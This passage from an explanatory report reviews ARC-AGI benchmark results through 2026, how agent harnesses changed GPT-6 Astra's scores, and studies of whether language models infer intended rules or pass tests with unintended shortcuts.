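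Private and semi-private scores therefore usually come from different kinds of system. The labels can also be misleading, because the competition's "public leaderboard" for ARC-AGI-2 shows results on the semi-private tasks. Scores on the public tasks are the least reliable, since anyone can train on those tasks or adjust a system until it solves them.

### Scores from 2024 to December 2026

In the 2024 competition, the best score on ARC-AGI-1's private test set rose from 33% to 55.5%. That December, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" by o3, an early OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering.

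Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. The team NVARC won the 2025 competition with 24.03% on the private tasks, and the runner-up scored 16.53%. Chollet and colleagues put NVARC's cost at $0.20 per task. Commercial models were already doing better on the semi-private tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task, and software from the company Poetiq, which had the model check and revise its answers, raised this to 54% at $31 per task. IntuitionLabs reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 83.3% and Gemini 3 Deep Think 84.6% in early 2026.

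The offline systems caught up within the year. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize released the results of that year's competition. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85%, the target ARC Prize had set in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

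Chollet and colleagues wrote in January that the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly an engineering problem, and the year's results support this. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It fit an open model with 176 billion parameters onto the permitted hardware and had several copies write and test programs for each puzzle. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices of this kind rather than to any single one. A much smaller model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the same leaderboard, which would have beaten every competition entry of the year before.

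Frontier models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to near-perfect within six months. ARC Prize now tests models with two kinds of surrounding software, or "harness", so the table has two columns.

| Model | Date of score | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
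| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |

The best offline entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra under the Standard harness. Competitors build their own harnesses, and a good one can raise a score substantially, so this result doesn't show that Tufa Labs had the better model.

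### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A harness determines what information a model receives and retains while it plays. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model write notes. The model has to work out again anything it leaves out of the notes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long.

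ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses and several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The table rounds costs to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
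| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap also exists at equal effort. More reasoning effort helped a lot under the Standard harness and hardly at all under the Provider Adapter. Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). This is what we would expect if the main problem was memory. Longer reasoning helps a model that has to work out the game again before every move, but matters less when the model can apply conclusions retained from earlier moves. Higher effort also lowered the cost, because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

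OpenAI had argued in July, before Astra's release, that models should keep more memory during the test. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, so testers should use the settings that customers get.

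According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to compare companies fairly. By September it was publishing both scores, and it now states in its testing policy that the harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

The Provider Adapter seems to be the better guide to whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and ARC Prize aims to test people and machines by the same procedure. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because it excludes their special features, though it partly measures how well a model writes notes. Comparisons that mix the two are misleading. Constantin points out that a widely shared one set Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness,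 which is still a huge improvement over Sol.

A harness can also do more than preserve memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% with the official harness. ARC Prize has not verified the new score, and it is somewhat inflated because they reran games that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. Even so, rerunning a few games could not plausibly account for most of an 82-point gain. In July, Sol evidently already had much of the ability it needed, but the official harness did not bring it out.

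### What a high score establishes

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A high ARC score is good evidence that a system can find unfamiliar rules in grids and simple games, but these are a small part of "any skill". Chollet and colleagues accept that reasoning models have shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve new problems without relying on stored knowledge. ARC Prize describes its benchmarks as measuring the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and it designs each new version to find a gap that the last one missed. A low score therefore shows that a system lacks something needed for AGI, but a system with a high score may still have gaps that the benchmark doesn't test.

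Constantin reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9% score. ARC Prize said it was not claiming AGI. ARC Prize is already developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

The other half of the definition is efficiency, which can be measured in actions or money, among other things. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots every score against cost, on the view that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but all its runs in the table above exceeded the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's policy. On ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points but multiplied the cost per task by about 38. The offline competition shows that high scores no longer require that kind of spending, at least on puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 type.

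Practice is the hardest part to measure, and Chollet's argument began with it. ARC scores are not adjusted for what a model saw in training. NVARC's winning entry in 2025 relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, and there are signs that commercial models have learned ARC's format too. Chollet and colleagues argue that the performance of these models still depends on how well their training data covers a subject. The human testers of ARC-AGI-2 solved its tasks with no prior training. A model that matches their score after practising on thousands of similar puzzles has acquired the same skill, but much less efficiently.

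## Can a model get the answer right without finding the rule?

*Code-driven Number Sequence Calculation* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the CodeSeq dataset, says that ARC and list functions contain "only superficial formal regularities among observations". Its examples are transformed shapes, substituted elements and local similarities, which a model can spot by comparing an input with its output. The paper argues that number sequences have deeper regularities, because nobody can see a formula just by looking at the terms.

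The only source they cite for the charge is a 2023 study by Qiu and colleagues, which doesn't support it. Qiu and colleagues used list functions and MiniARC, a version of ARC with 5-by-5 grids, to test induction, and they criticize GPT-4, not the tasks. On MiniARC, GPT-4 got 33.1% of outputs right when it predicted them directly, but at most 18.7% when it had to write a rule first. To explain this result, Qiu and colleagues suggest that some MiniARC tasks may depend heavily on pattern matching. This is the closest they come to the charge, but it is a much weaker claim and concerns only MiniARC.

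The criticism could still be true. It combines three claims that need different evidence: that the rules are shallow, that the scoring accepts right answers from wrong rules, and that models actually answer by surface matching. A test with deep rules can still have scoring that accepts right answers from wrong rules, and a model can find the rule even on a test it could have passed without doing so.

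### Are the rules shallow?

A solver can spot some rules by comparing the inputs with the outputs, such as the list function that always writes a 4 in fourth place. But when the rule is to add up the list, the output usually appears nowhere in the input. The solver then has no element to follow or similarity to notice, and has to think of keeping a running total.

Another list function, from Qiu and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with people, looks more superficial than it is. Its observations include:

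- [97, 97, 97, 97] → [97, 97, 97]
- [4, 4, 4] → [4, 4]
- [33, 0, 4, 1, 2, 24, 66] → [ ]
- [76, 42, 17, 76, 17] → [76, 17]

One person described the rule as keeping only the numbers that have appeared earlier in the list. Every output element is a copy of an input element, but whether the rule keeps a number depends on all the numbers before it, so it drops the first 76 and keeps the second. A program for this rule has to record which numbers have appeared, updating the record at every step, and recursion is a natural way to write it.

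ARC tasks have a similar range. The examples in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) include extending a diagonal line from an object to the edge of the grid, which a solver can almost see, and recognising a shape after rotation or reflection, which takes more work. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much deeper ARC task. Each input contains a framed pattern with isolated coloured cells around it. The output is the pattern in one of eight orientations, and the coloured cells determine which. The solver has to find the frame, extract the pattern, work out all eight rotations and reflections, compare each with the coloured cells and output the one that matches.

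Copying the transformation from a demonstration doesn't work here, because the solver has to find the right one again for each input. Two of the most common wrong answers match the result of always mirroring the pattern or always rotating it by 180 degrees. Replacing the search with a fixed transformation makes fourteen lines of the task's solution program unnecessary.

In compositional tasks like this, each step uses the result of the previous one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) names rules of more than two or three steps as one of the main obstacles for the methods of early 2026, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 50 operations to choose from, there are 2,500 two-step programs and 6.25 million four-step ones. Some systems have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but the number of steps in a rule doesn't depend on whether a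 machine can find it.

The claim that these tasks contain only superficial regularities is false, and Chen and colleagues' own results are also hard to reconcile with it. They report that o3-mini found the general term for 73.2% of their sequence problems but solved only 34.5% of ARC tasks. The gap was even larger for Claude Sonnet 4 (75.7% and 23.8%) and DeepSeek-R1 (62.2% and 15.8%). If ARC required only a comparison of visible features, we would expect models to do better on ARC than on the sequences. The comparison is rough, because grids give models more chances to make small mistakes and CodeSeq presents each sequence in a story that may give away part of the rule.

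### How a wrong rule passes the test

In one ConceptARC task, shapes overlap like sheets of paper, and the solver has to identify the one at the bottom. Beger and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 used a wrong rule that works surprisingly well. It chose the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them.

Two small grids show how this works, with R for red and B for blue:

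```
The rules agree        The rules disagree
R R R R .              R R R R R
R R R R .              R R B R R
R R B B B              R B B B R
R R B B B              R R B R R
. . B B B              R R R R R
```

On the left, a blue square covers a corner of a red one. Red has 12 visible cells in a 4-by-4 rectangle (a density of 0.75), and blue fills its rectangle (a density of 1). The density rule correctly picks red. Covering part of a solid shape often lowers its density, so the rule works for many piles of squares. On the right, a blue cross lies on a red square. The cross has 5 cells in a 3-by-3 rectangle (0.56) and red has 20 visible cells in a 5-by-5 one (0.80), so the density rule wrongly picks the cross, which is on top.

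Claude's rule fits all the demonstrations in the real task and would also give the right answer on the task's other test inputs, so no score based on those outputs could have revealed its flaw.

A wrong rule can go unnoticed in the same way with the list function with repeated numbers. GPT-4's rule removes the last occurrence of each number, whereas the person's rule removes the first. Both rules fit the four observations above, and both turn [5, 8, 5] into [5]. But GPT-4's rule turns [1, 2, 2, 1] into [1, 2], and the person's rule turns it into [2, 1]. Both rules would pass a test that used only [5, 8, 5].

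Beger and colleagues classified each rule a model stated as the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or one that did not fit. Combining these classifications with the models' accuracy gives an estimate of how often a held-out test input exposes an unintended rule. When o3 stated the intended rule, its output grid was right about 96% of the time. When it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations, its grid was still right about 55% of the time, compared with about 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for Claude Sonnet 4. A single test input therefore failed to expose roughly half of these unintended rules from o3 and Gemini.

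In some tasks only a few outputs are plausible, so a model can guess correctly without finding the rule. Beger and colleagues describe one where the answer had to be a cyan line either along the top or down the right-hand side. A model that noticed this could guess between the two and be right about half the time.

More test inputs make this kind of luck less likely. A rule that is right on half of all inputs passes one test half the time, three independent tests one time in eight, and ten about one time in a thousand. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new tasks, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test input in 93.21% of tasks but all ten in only 23.17%.

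Not all of that gap comes from wrong rules. A model that inferred every rule correctly but made errors in 5% of its output grids would get all ten right in only about 60% of tasks. But another of their experiments suggests that incomplete rules are an important part of the problem. They trained a small network from scratch on the demonstrations. It solved all ten test inputs in 2% of tasks with three demonstrations per task, and in 58.3% with 24. Extra demonstrations rule out more wrong rules, but they also give the network more training data.

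A test needs inputs that separate the intended rule from its likely alternatives, not just a large number of inputs. Claude's density rule would still give the right answer on a hundred piles of solid squares. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes a set of 12,000 synthetic rules in which each task distinguishes its rule from a shortlist of similar ones. But designers can rule out only the shortcuts they think of. In this set, every input has six colours and most outputs are smaller than their inputs, and a model can learn these patterns as shortcuts.

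Held-out inputs catch some wrong rules that fit every demonstration. In an ARC task from *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), five attempts to write a program all produced an arithmetic rule that reproduced the demonstrations perfectly. On the held-out input, all five drew a border five cells thick instead of four. Their shared mistake made their agreement look like strong evidence for a wrong rule.

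### GPT-4 could propose rules but not apply them

Lax scoring matters more if models take advantage of it, and the early evidence on whether they do is mixed. Qiu and colleagues' study shows why. They had GPT-4 propose up to five rules and used a conventional program to check each one against the observations. They then showed GPT-4 where the best rule failed and let it try again, for up to three rounds. This raised the share of list functions for which GPT-4 got every test output right from 39.6% to 61.2%.

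Writing rules that work on new inputs for 61% of list functions shows that a model can do induction, even if it doesn't use a rule when it answers directly. The model had trouble applying the rules. On the command-translation task mentioned earlier, GPT-4's rules usually worked when a program applied them but almost never when GPT-4 applied them itself.

The way GPT-4 revised its rules looks more like surface matching. When a rule failed on an example, GPT-4 usually kept the rule and added an exception for that example. For one list function, it first proposed "remove the value 2", then changed this to removing the 6 if there was one and otherwise removing the 2. A person would probably suspect by then that the rule had nothing to do with 2 or 6.

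GPT-4 differed most clearly from people on MiniARC. In one puzzle, yellow blocks fall and complete rows vanish, as in Tetris. One person wrote, "Drop the object. If a full row is created, delete it". GPT-4 wrote conditions for individual cells, such as what to do with a 1 that has a 0 on either side. When Qiu and colleagues changed one or two numbers in one of eight outputs, GPT-4's performance fell substantially. People also did worse with wrong examples, but their relative drop was smaller.

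### Do models rely on nearby examples?

*MIRAGE* most directly tests whether models answer by resemblance. Its rules transform short lists of digits by adding, copying, swapping or replacing elements, or by multiplying them and adding a constant. A computer generates the observations, so the researchers could control how close the observations were to the test input. The distance between two lists is the largest difference at any position, so [3, 3, 7] is at distance 1 from [3, 4, 7].

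GPT-4o got 66% of outputs right when given five random observations of five-digit lists. Its accuracy rose to 84% when every observation was within distance 1 of the test input, and fell to 49% when every observation differed from it by more than 1 in every position. The same pattern appeared when the problems were written as stories, code or strings of letters. *MIRAGE* concludes that language models are "good neighbor-based reasoners".

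The effect is real, but nearby examples can be legitimate evidence. The rules in *MIRAGE* are continuous, so nearby inputs have nearby outputs, and a sensible solver would give those examples extra weight. Copying the nearest answer also isn't enough, because the output has to match exactly. Suppose the rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C] and the examples include [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7]. The right answer for [3, 4, 7] is [11, 11, 7]. To get that answer from the nearby example, the model has to apply part of the rule, namely that raising the middle number by 1 raises the first two outputs by 1.

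GPT-4o still got 49% of the outputs exactly right when it had no close neighbours to use, which suggests that it doesn't rely only on them. Another experiment also suggests this. With three observations, corrupting one at random cut GPT-4o's accuracy on outputs from 66% to 15%. If the model had relied only on the nearest observation, the corruption would have hit that observation about a third of the time, and accuracy should have fallen by about a third. The much larger fall suggests that the model was combining the observations.

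*MIRAGE* has a better argument that the models' rules were often only local. After a model answered a test input correctly, the researchers tried it on other inputs with the same rule. When the observations were close to the original test input, GPT-4o got more than 90% of the other inputs within distance 1 right in one format, but only around half of all possible inputs right in another. A solver that had found the general rule would do well on all of them. But similar observations rule out fewer hypotheses, so even a good solver might settle on a rule that works only for nearby inputs. When the observations were more spread out, GPT-4o also succeeded on more distant inputs, as a solver looking for a rule would.

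These models are all old, and they answered without the long reasoning that current models do. *MIRAGE* shows that they relied heavily on resemblance, but they may also have used other methods.

### An audit of stated rules

Beger and colleagues gave 480 ConceptARC test grids to three newer models that reason before they answer (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and classified the rules by hand. On a sample of 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed 84.8% of the time on average. The table shows the results when the models received the grids as numbers and could run Python. The results for people leave out the rules the team couldn't classify.

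| | Output grids correct | Correct grids with the intended rule | With an unintended rule that fits | With a rule that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

o3 slightly outperformed people when only the output grids were scored, but fell behind when answers also had to state the intended rule. A model could have solved a puzzle in some way other than the rule it wrote down. But the written rule matched the model's output grid in more than 90% of cases, including many where the grid was wrong, so the written rules are probably a reasonable guide to how the models produced their grids.

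Many of the unintended rules used the digits that represent colours, which the designers meant to be arbitrary labels. In a task about objects above and below one another, o3 looked for "the largest non-zero colour", which worked because the odd colour out happened to have the higher number in every demonstration. This is a clear case of surface matching, because recolouring the puzzle would break the rule without changing anything a person would consider important.

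Other rules in the "unintended" column look better than the label suggests. For a task about what is inside or outside a shape, Gemini checked whether a cell touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. This rule is close to a definition of "outside", because a region is outside a closed shape exactly when a path leads from it to the edge without crossing the shape. The rule is less natural for a person, but not obviously shallower. Beger and colleagues treat it as a substitute for the concept of containment, though they don't call such rules incorrect, only different from the ones the designers intended.

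The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures and had no digits to exploit. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they received the grids as numbers. When o3 received images, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. But o3 could use Python to turn the images back into numbers, so this result doesn't show whether its shortcuts depend on having the grids as numbers.

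### How ARC's format got into the models

In ARC's public files, 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training.

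Knowing that 3 means green isn't enough to solve a puzzle, and the private tasks were still private. Chollet and colleagues are concerned about a subtler problem they call overfitting on knowledge. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. A reasoning model can also adapt what it has learned to somewhat different tasks. If the private tasks closely resemble the public ones, enough practice on the public ones can let a model do well on both, even if it can't handle tasks that are much less familiar. ARC Prize (2025) believes this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but can't tell whether it is deliberate or how much it raises scores.

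Hidden test sets make it harder for a model to memorise answers, but it can still become familiar with the kind of question. People benefit from familiarity too, but it matters here because ARC is meant to measure how well a solver does without practice.

To measure the effect, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits that represent colours with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle logically the same, and gave both versions to GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and from 23% to 15% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. A solver that had found the rule in each puzzle should score the same on both versions.

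They interpret the drop as overfitting to ARC's numbers. Some of it may reflect a general difficulty with grids of punctuation marks, which are much rarer in training data than grids of digits. Keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one represents could separate the two explanations. Either way, GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its success there didn't depend on the familiar digits.

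### People also take shortcuts

LeGris and colleagues studied wrong answers from more than 1,700 people who attempted ARC-AGI-1 tasks. For each wrong grid, they gave a language model the program for the correct rule and asked it to edit a few lines so that the program produced the person's answer. They kept an edited program only if running it gave exactly that grid. They found such programs for 49.1% of the wrong attempts they tried to explain. Many human mistakes therefore seem to come from rules close to the right one.

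The mistaken rules were also simpler. On the training tasks, the edited programs were on average 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. The editing method tends to shorten programs, but only by 5.2% when the researchers asked for programs that gave the right answer. People seemed to simplify more when the true rule was longer. About a fifth of the explained errors came from a rule that fitted only some of the demonstrations, often the first one or the first few. Those people apparently found a rule that worked at the start and did not check it against the rest.

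Like people, large reasoning models tended to simplify rules and explain only part of the evidence, and the extent depended on their reasoning effort. Taking shortcuts therefore doesn't by itself distinguish models from people.

People and o3 may take different kinds of shortcuts, though. Only 1.7% of the explained human errors came from a rule that fitted every demonstration, whereas 52.1% of o3's wrong grids in Beger and colleagues' audit came with such a rule. The two studies used different puzzles and methods, and the human study's search for small edits to the correct program would miss a strange rule like Claude's density measure. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people tend to go wrong by checking too little, while o3 often went wrong by finding an odd rule that fitted every demonstration.

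### Evidence from newer models

Mondorf and colleagues tested eight open models released up to 2026. On average, the models got 54.39% of outputs right on the original ConceptARC but only 31.18% on the new tasks. The original has been public since 2023, so the models may have seen its answers. The new tasks may also be harder, since some require the solver to show a count as stripes drawn over the input grid.

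The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, did much better on some concepts than on others. It scored 83.27% on tasks about the centre of something and 80.73% on extending lines to a boundary, but 40.27% on putting objects in order, 36.27% on same and different, and 33.30% on counting. The easy concepts involve positions visible in the grid, while the hard ones require comparing objects. This pattern would appear if the model relied on visible features, but also if it found the rules and had trouble counting.

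To resolve this ambiguity, Mondorf and colleagues recorded the model's internal state just after it had read the three demonstrations. They tested whether tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar states than tasks with different operations. In the early layers, the states mainly reflected how the grids looked. By the middle layers, tasks with the same operation had more similar states in 73.4% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers compared only tasks whose grids looked alike, the figure was still 71.6%, whereas a measure based on visual features alone reached about 60%.

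This is good evidence that the model represents what happens to the objects as well as what the grids look like, since surface matching alone would be hard to reconcile with the result. But a rule must also specify which objects move and where, and the model's internal states for tasks that select objects in the same way were only slightly more similar than chance, at 57.7%. Mondorf and colleagues also note that they haven't shown that the model uses these representations to produce its answers. They could test this by altering the internal state and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

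Neither this study nor the audit of stated rules covers the systems with the highest ARC scores in late 2026. A similar audit of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would show whether they find the intended rules more often or are just better at finding some rule that passes.

### Which of the three claims stands?

Tests that check one or two outputs fairly often accept wrong rules. This is a fault in how people score the tasks. Number sequences can have the same problem, since a formula can match every term that a test checks and then give the wrong next one. Better-chosen test inputs would reduce the problem without changing the rules.

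The rules are shallow in some individual tasks, but not in general. Surface matching explains some of the models' correct answers, and for o3 on ConceptARC a reasonable upper estimate is about a quarter. For most of its correct answers, o3 also gave the intended rule, which would be very hard to explain if it were only matching surface features.

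## Should a model state the rule or predict the answer directly?

A model trained on inductive puzzles can be taught to state the rule or to predict the output directly. For the list function "keep the largest number", the target could be a short program that returns the largest element, or just the output [6] for the input [3, 6, 2]. A computer can check the program by running it on the observed examples, but it can't check a bare output this way. However, a program has to spell out every detail of the rule, which is hard for some rules. A model that only predicts outputs can use any method that works, including surface matching.

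### Hypothesis Search

In 2023, researchers usually tested language models on ARC by showing them the demonstrations and asking for the output grid. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 propose and test rules instead. For each puzzle, GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses in English, condensed them to eight, and wrote eight Python programs for each of those. A computer ran the programs on the demonstrations and kept one that reproduced them all. If none did, GPT-4 received the errors and revised its programs, for up to three rounds. If there was still no perfect program, the answer came from the one that got the most demonstrations right.

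Wang and colleagues compared this procedure with two simpler ones on 100 ARC tasks, 100 list functions and 108 tasks from 1D-ARC, a version of ARC with only one row of cells:

| Method | ARC | 1D-ARC | List functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output directly | 17% | 39.6% | 31% |
| Write programs only | 23% | 61.1% | 59% |
| Write hypotheses, then programs | 30% | 73.1% | 69% |

Direct prediction (first row) is at a disadvantage because it made one guess, while the other methods wrote dozens of programs and could choose among them. It is unclear how much the English hypotheses helped on ARC. Before any revision, the full procedure scored 24%, one point more than programs alone, and revision added another six points. The list-function comparison is cleaner because both methods wrote 64 programs per task, and the hypotheses added ten points.

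Running the rule as a program made a clearer difference. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 rules written by people, and it solved 45% of the ARC tasks when it turned the rules into programs but only 19% when it applied them itself. Qiu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 had trouble following its own rules.

Hypothesis Search wasn't the best ARC solver of its time. It was tested on tasks from ARC's training set, which is easier than the evaluation set, and the program that won the first ARC competition in 2020 solved 43% of those tasks. That program searches through combinations of hand-written grid operations and doesn't use a language model.

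Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive or Deductive?*, used the same division of labour to measure induction by itself. In their method, SolverLearner, the model sees the examples and writes a function, and a Python interpreter applies the function to new inputs. A slip in applying the rule therefore can't lower the score. GPT-4's functions were perfect or nearly perfect on most of the tasks, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that language models are much better at induction than at deduction. (CoDI, a training method covered later, also separates the rule-writer from the solver.)

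The conclusion is too broad for the tasks tested. One task was addition in an unfamiliar number base. Suppose the examples include 57 + 34 = 113. In the last column, 7 + 4 is eleven and the written digit is 3, so the base must divide the difference, eight. The digit 7 requires a base above seven, which leaves only base 8. A solver that treats the base as unknown has a short list of possible rules and can find the right one from a single example. The ARC puzzles in Hypothesis Search had no such short list, and GPT-4 found a correct rule for only 49 of the 100.

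### The same network trained both ways

Li and colleagues compared ways of training a single model, whereas Hypothesis Search compared ways of prompting one. They started with 100 Python programs that people had written to solve ARC training tasks, each with a second program that generates new input grids. They used GPT-4o-mini to recombine these into 100,000 new puzzles, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the puzzles in two ways, once to write the program that solves the puzzle and once to output the answer grid directly.

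On the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the program-writer solved 11.1% and the direct predictor 13.5%, and each failed most of the tasks that the other solved. Networks that start from different random numbers always solve somewhat different tasks, so Li and colleagues trained many copies of each kind to check whether this explained the difference. The tasks a copy solved correlated strongly with those solved by other copies of its kind, but not with those solved by copies of the other kind, so the difference came from the training target rather than the random numbers.

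Programs did better on tasks that need exact calculation or several steps. On ConceptARC, for example, the model that wrote programs was better at counting, while the model that predicted answers directly was better at judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Counting takes a few lines of code, which work as well for nine objects as for three. "More horizontal" is easy to see but awkward to define for a ragged shape with a few stray cells. A network can learn it from many examples without a definition.

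Li and colleagues then scaled both methods up, using 160 hand-written programs and about 400,000 puzzles:

| Method | Public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Write up to 20,000 programs per task | 38.0% |
| Predict directly | 29.1% |
| Predict directly, with test-time training | 39.3% |
| Predict directly, with test-time training and reranking | 43.0% |
| Programs and direct prediction combined | 56.8% |

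The combined system uses a program if one reproduces every demonstration, and otherwise predicts the answer directly. It solved nearly 57% of tasks, close to the average person's 60.2% but well short of the best people's 97.8%. Separately, the two methods solved 38% and 43%, so they can have solved at most about 24% of tasks in common.

The ranking of the two methods is less certain than the benefit of combining them. The larger dataset included 100,000 extra puzzles that only the direct predictor trained on, so the 43% and the 38% come from different training data. The comparison also depends on how much computation is available. For the official competition, Li and colleagues had to build a version that used less computation, writing only a few hundred programs per task and skipping test-time training. On the private tasks, its programs alone solved 4%, direct prediction 18%, and the combination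 19%. Writing programs works well when a system can make thousands of attempts, because it needs only one good program and can recognise the bad ones.

### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training, which raised the direct predictor's score by about ten points, means training a model on a puzzle's own demonstrations before it answers. The usual method is to hide one demonstration's output and train the model to predict it from its input and the other demonstrations. A puzzle with three demonstrations gives three exercises. Rotating and reflecting the grids turns each exercise into eight, and swapping colours produces many more. The model trains briefly on these and then predicts the output for the test input.

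The small puzzle from the ARC section, where only the third demonstration rules out "keep the shape furthest left", shows why this could help. When the third demonstration is hidden, a model that applies that rule predicts the wrong output, and training moves its parameters away from the rule. The demonstrations thus help eliminate wrong rules, as running a program does in Hypothesis Search, but nobody can read the resulting rule because it exists only as small changes to the parameters.

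Reranking, the other addition in the table, makes the model score each candidate answer in several rotated or recoloured versions of the puzzle. The system then submits the answers to which the model assigns high probability across all versions. Reranking alone raised the direct predictor from 29.1% to 35.3%.

Test-time training works surprisingly well with tiny models. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public tasks, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, N8python reports that a 50-million-parameter model went from 9% to 47.75% with test-time training. That jump exaggerates the effect, because the model was allowed one answer for the first score and two, chosen from 128 candidates, for the second.

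The winner of the 2025 competition, NVARC, worked this way. NVIDIA, whose researchers built it, emphasises that its 4-billion-parameter model outperformed far larger ones. Before the competition, the team had also trained the model on millions of examples derived from synthetic puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* tested whether still more training on puzzles would help. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised the average score on the semi-private tasks from 28.96% to 31.72%. Adding tasks from the 12,000 synthetic rules described earlier brought no further gain, even when the training included all 95,993 tasks. The model may have already learned what it could from synthetic puzzles, or these puzzles may have been too unlike ARC. The output grid was the same size as the input in about 10% of the synthetic examples, compared with 70% in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation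 tasks.

### Programs that fit and still fail

In 2023 GPT-4 did better when it wrote programs than when it predicted the answer directly, but a newer model did worse. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. It solved 93 when it answered with grids and 68 with the best method that required a program.

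The gap isn't due to direct prediction having more calls to the model, 16.7 per task compared with at most 16 for the program methods. With only 1.4 calls per task, direct prediction scored the equivalent of 63.8 tasks, and the best program method needed more than five calls per task to match that.

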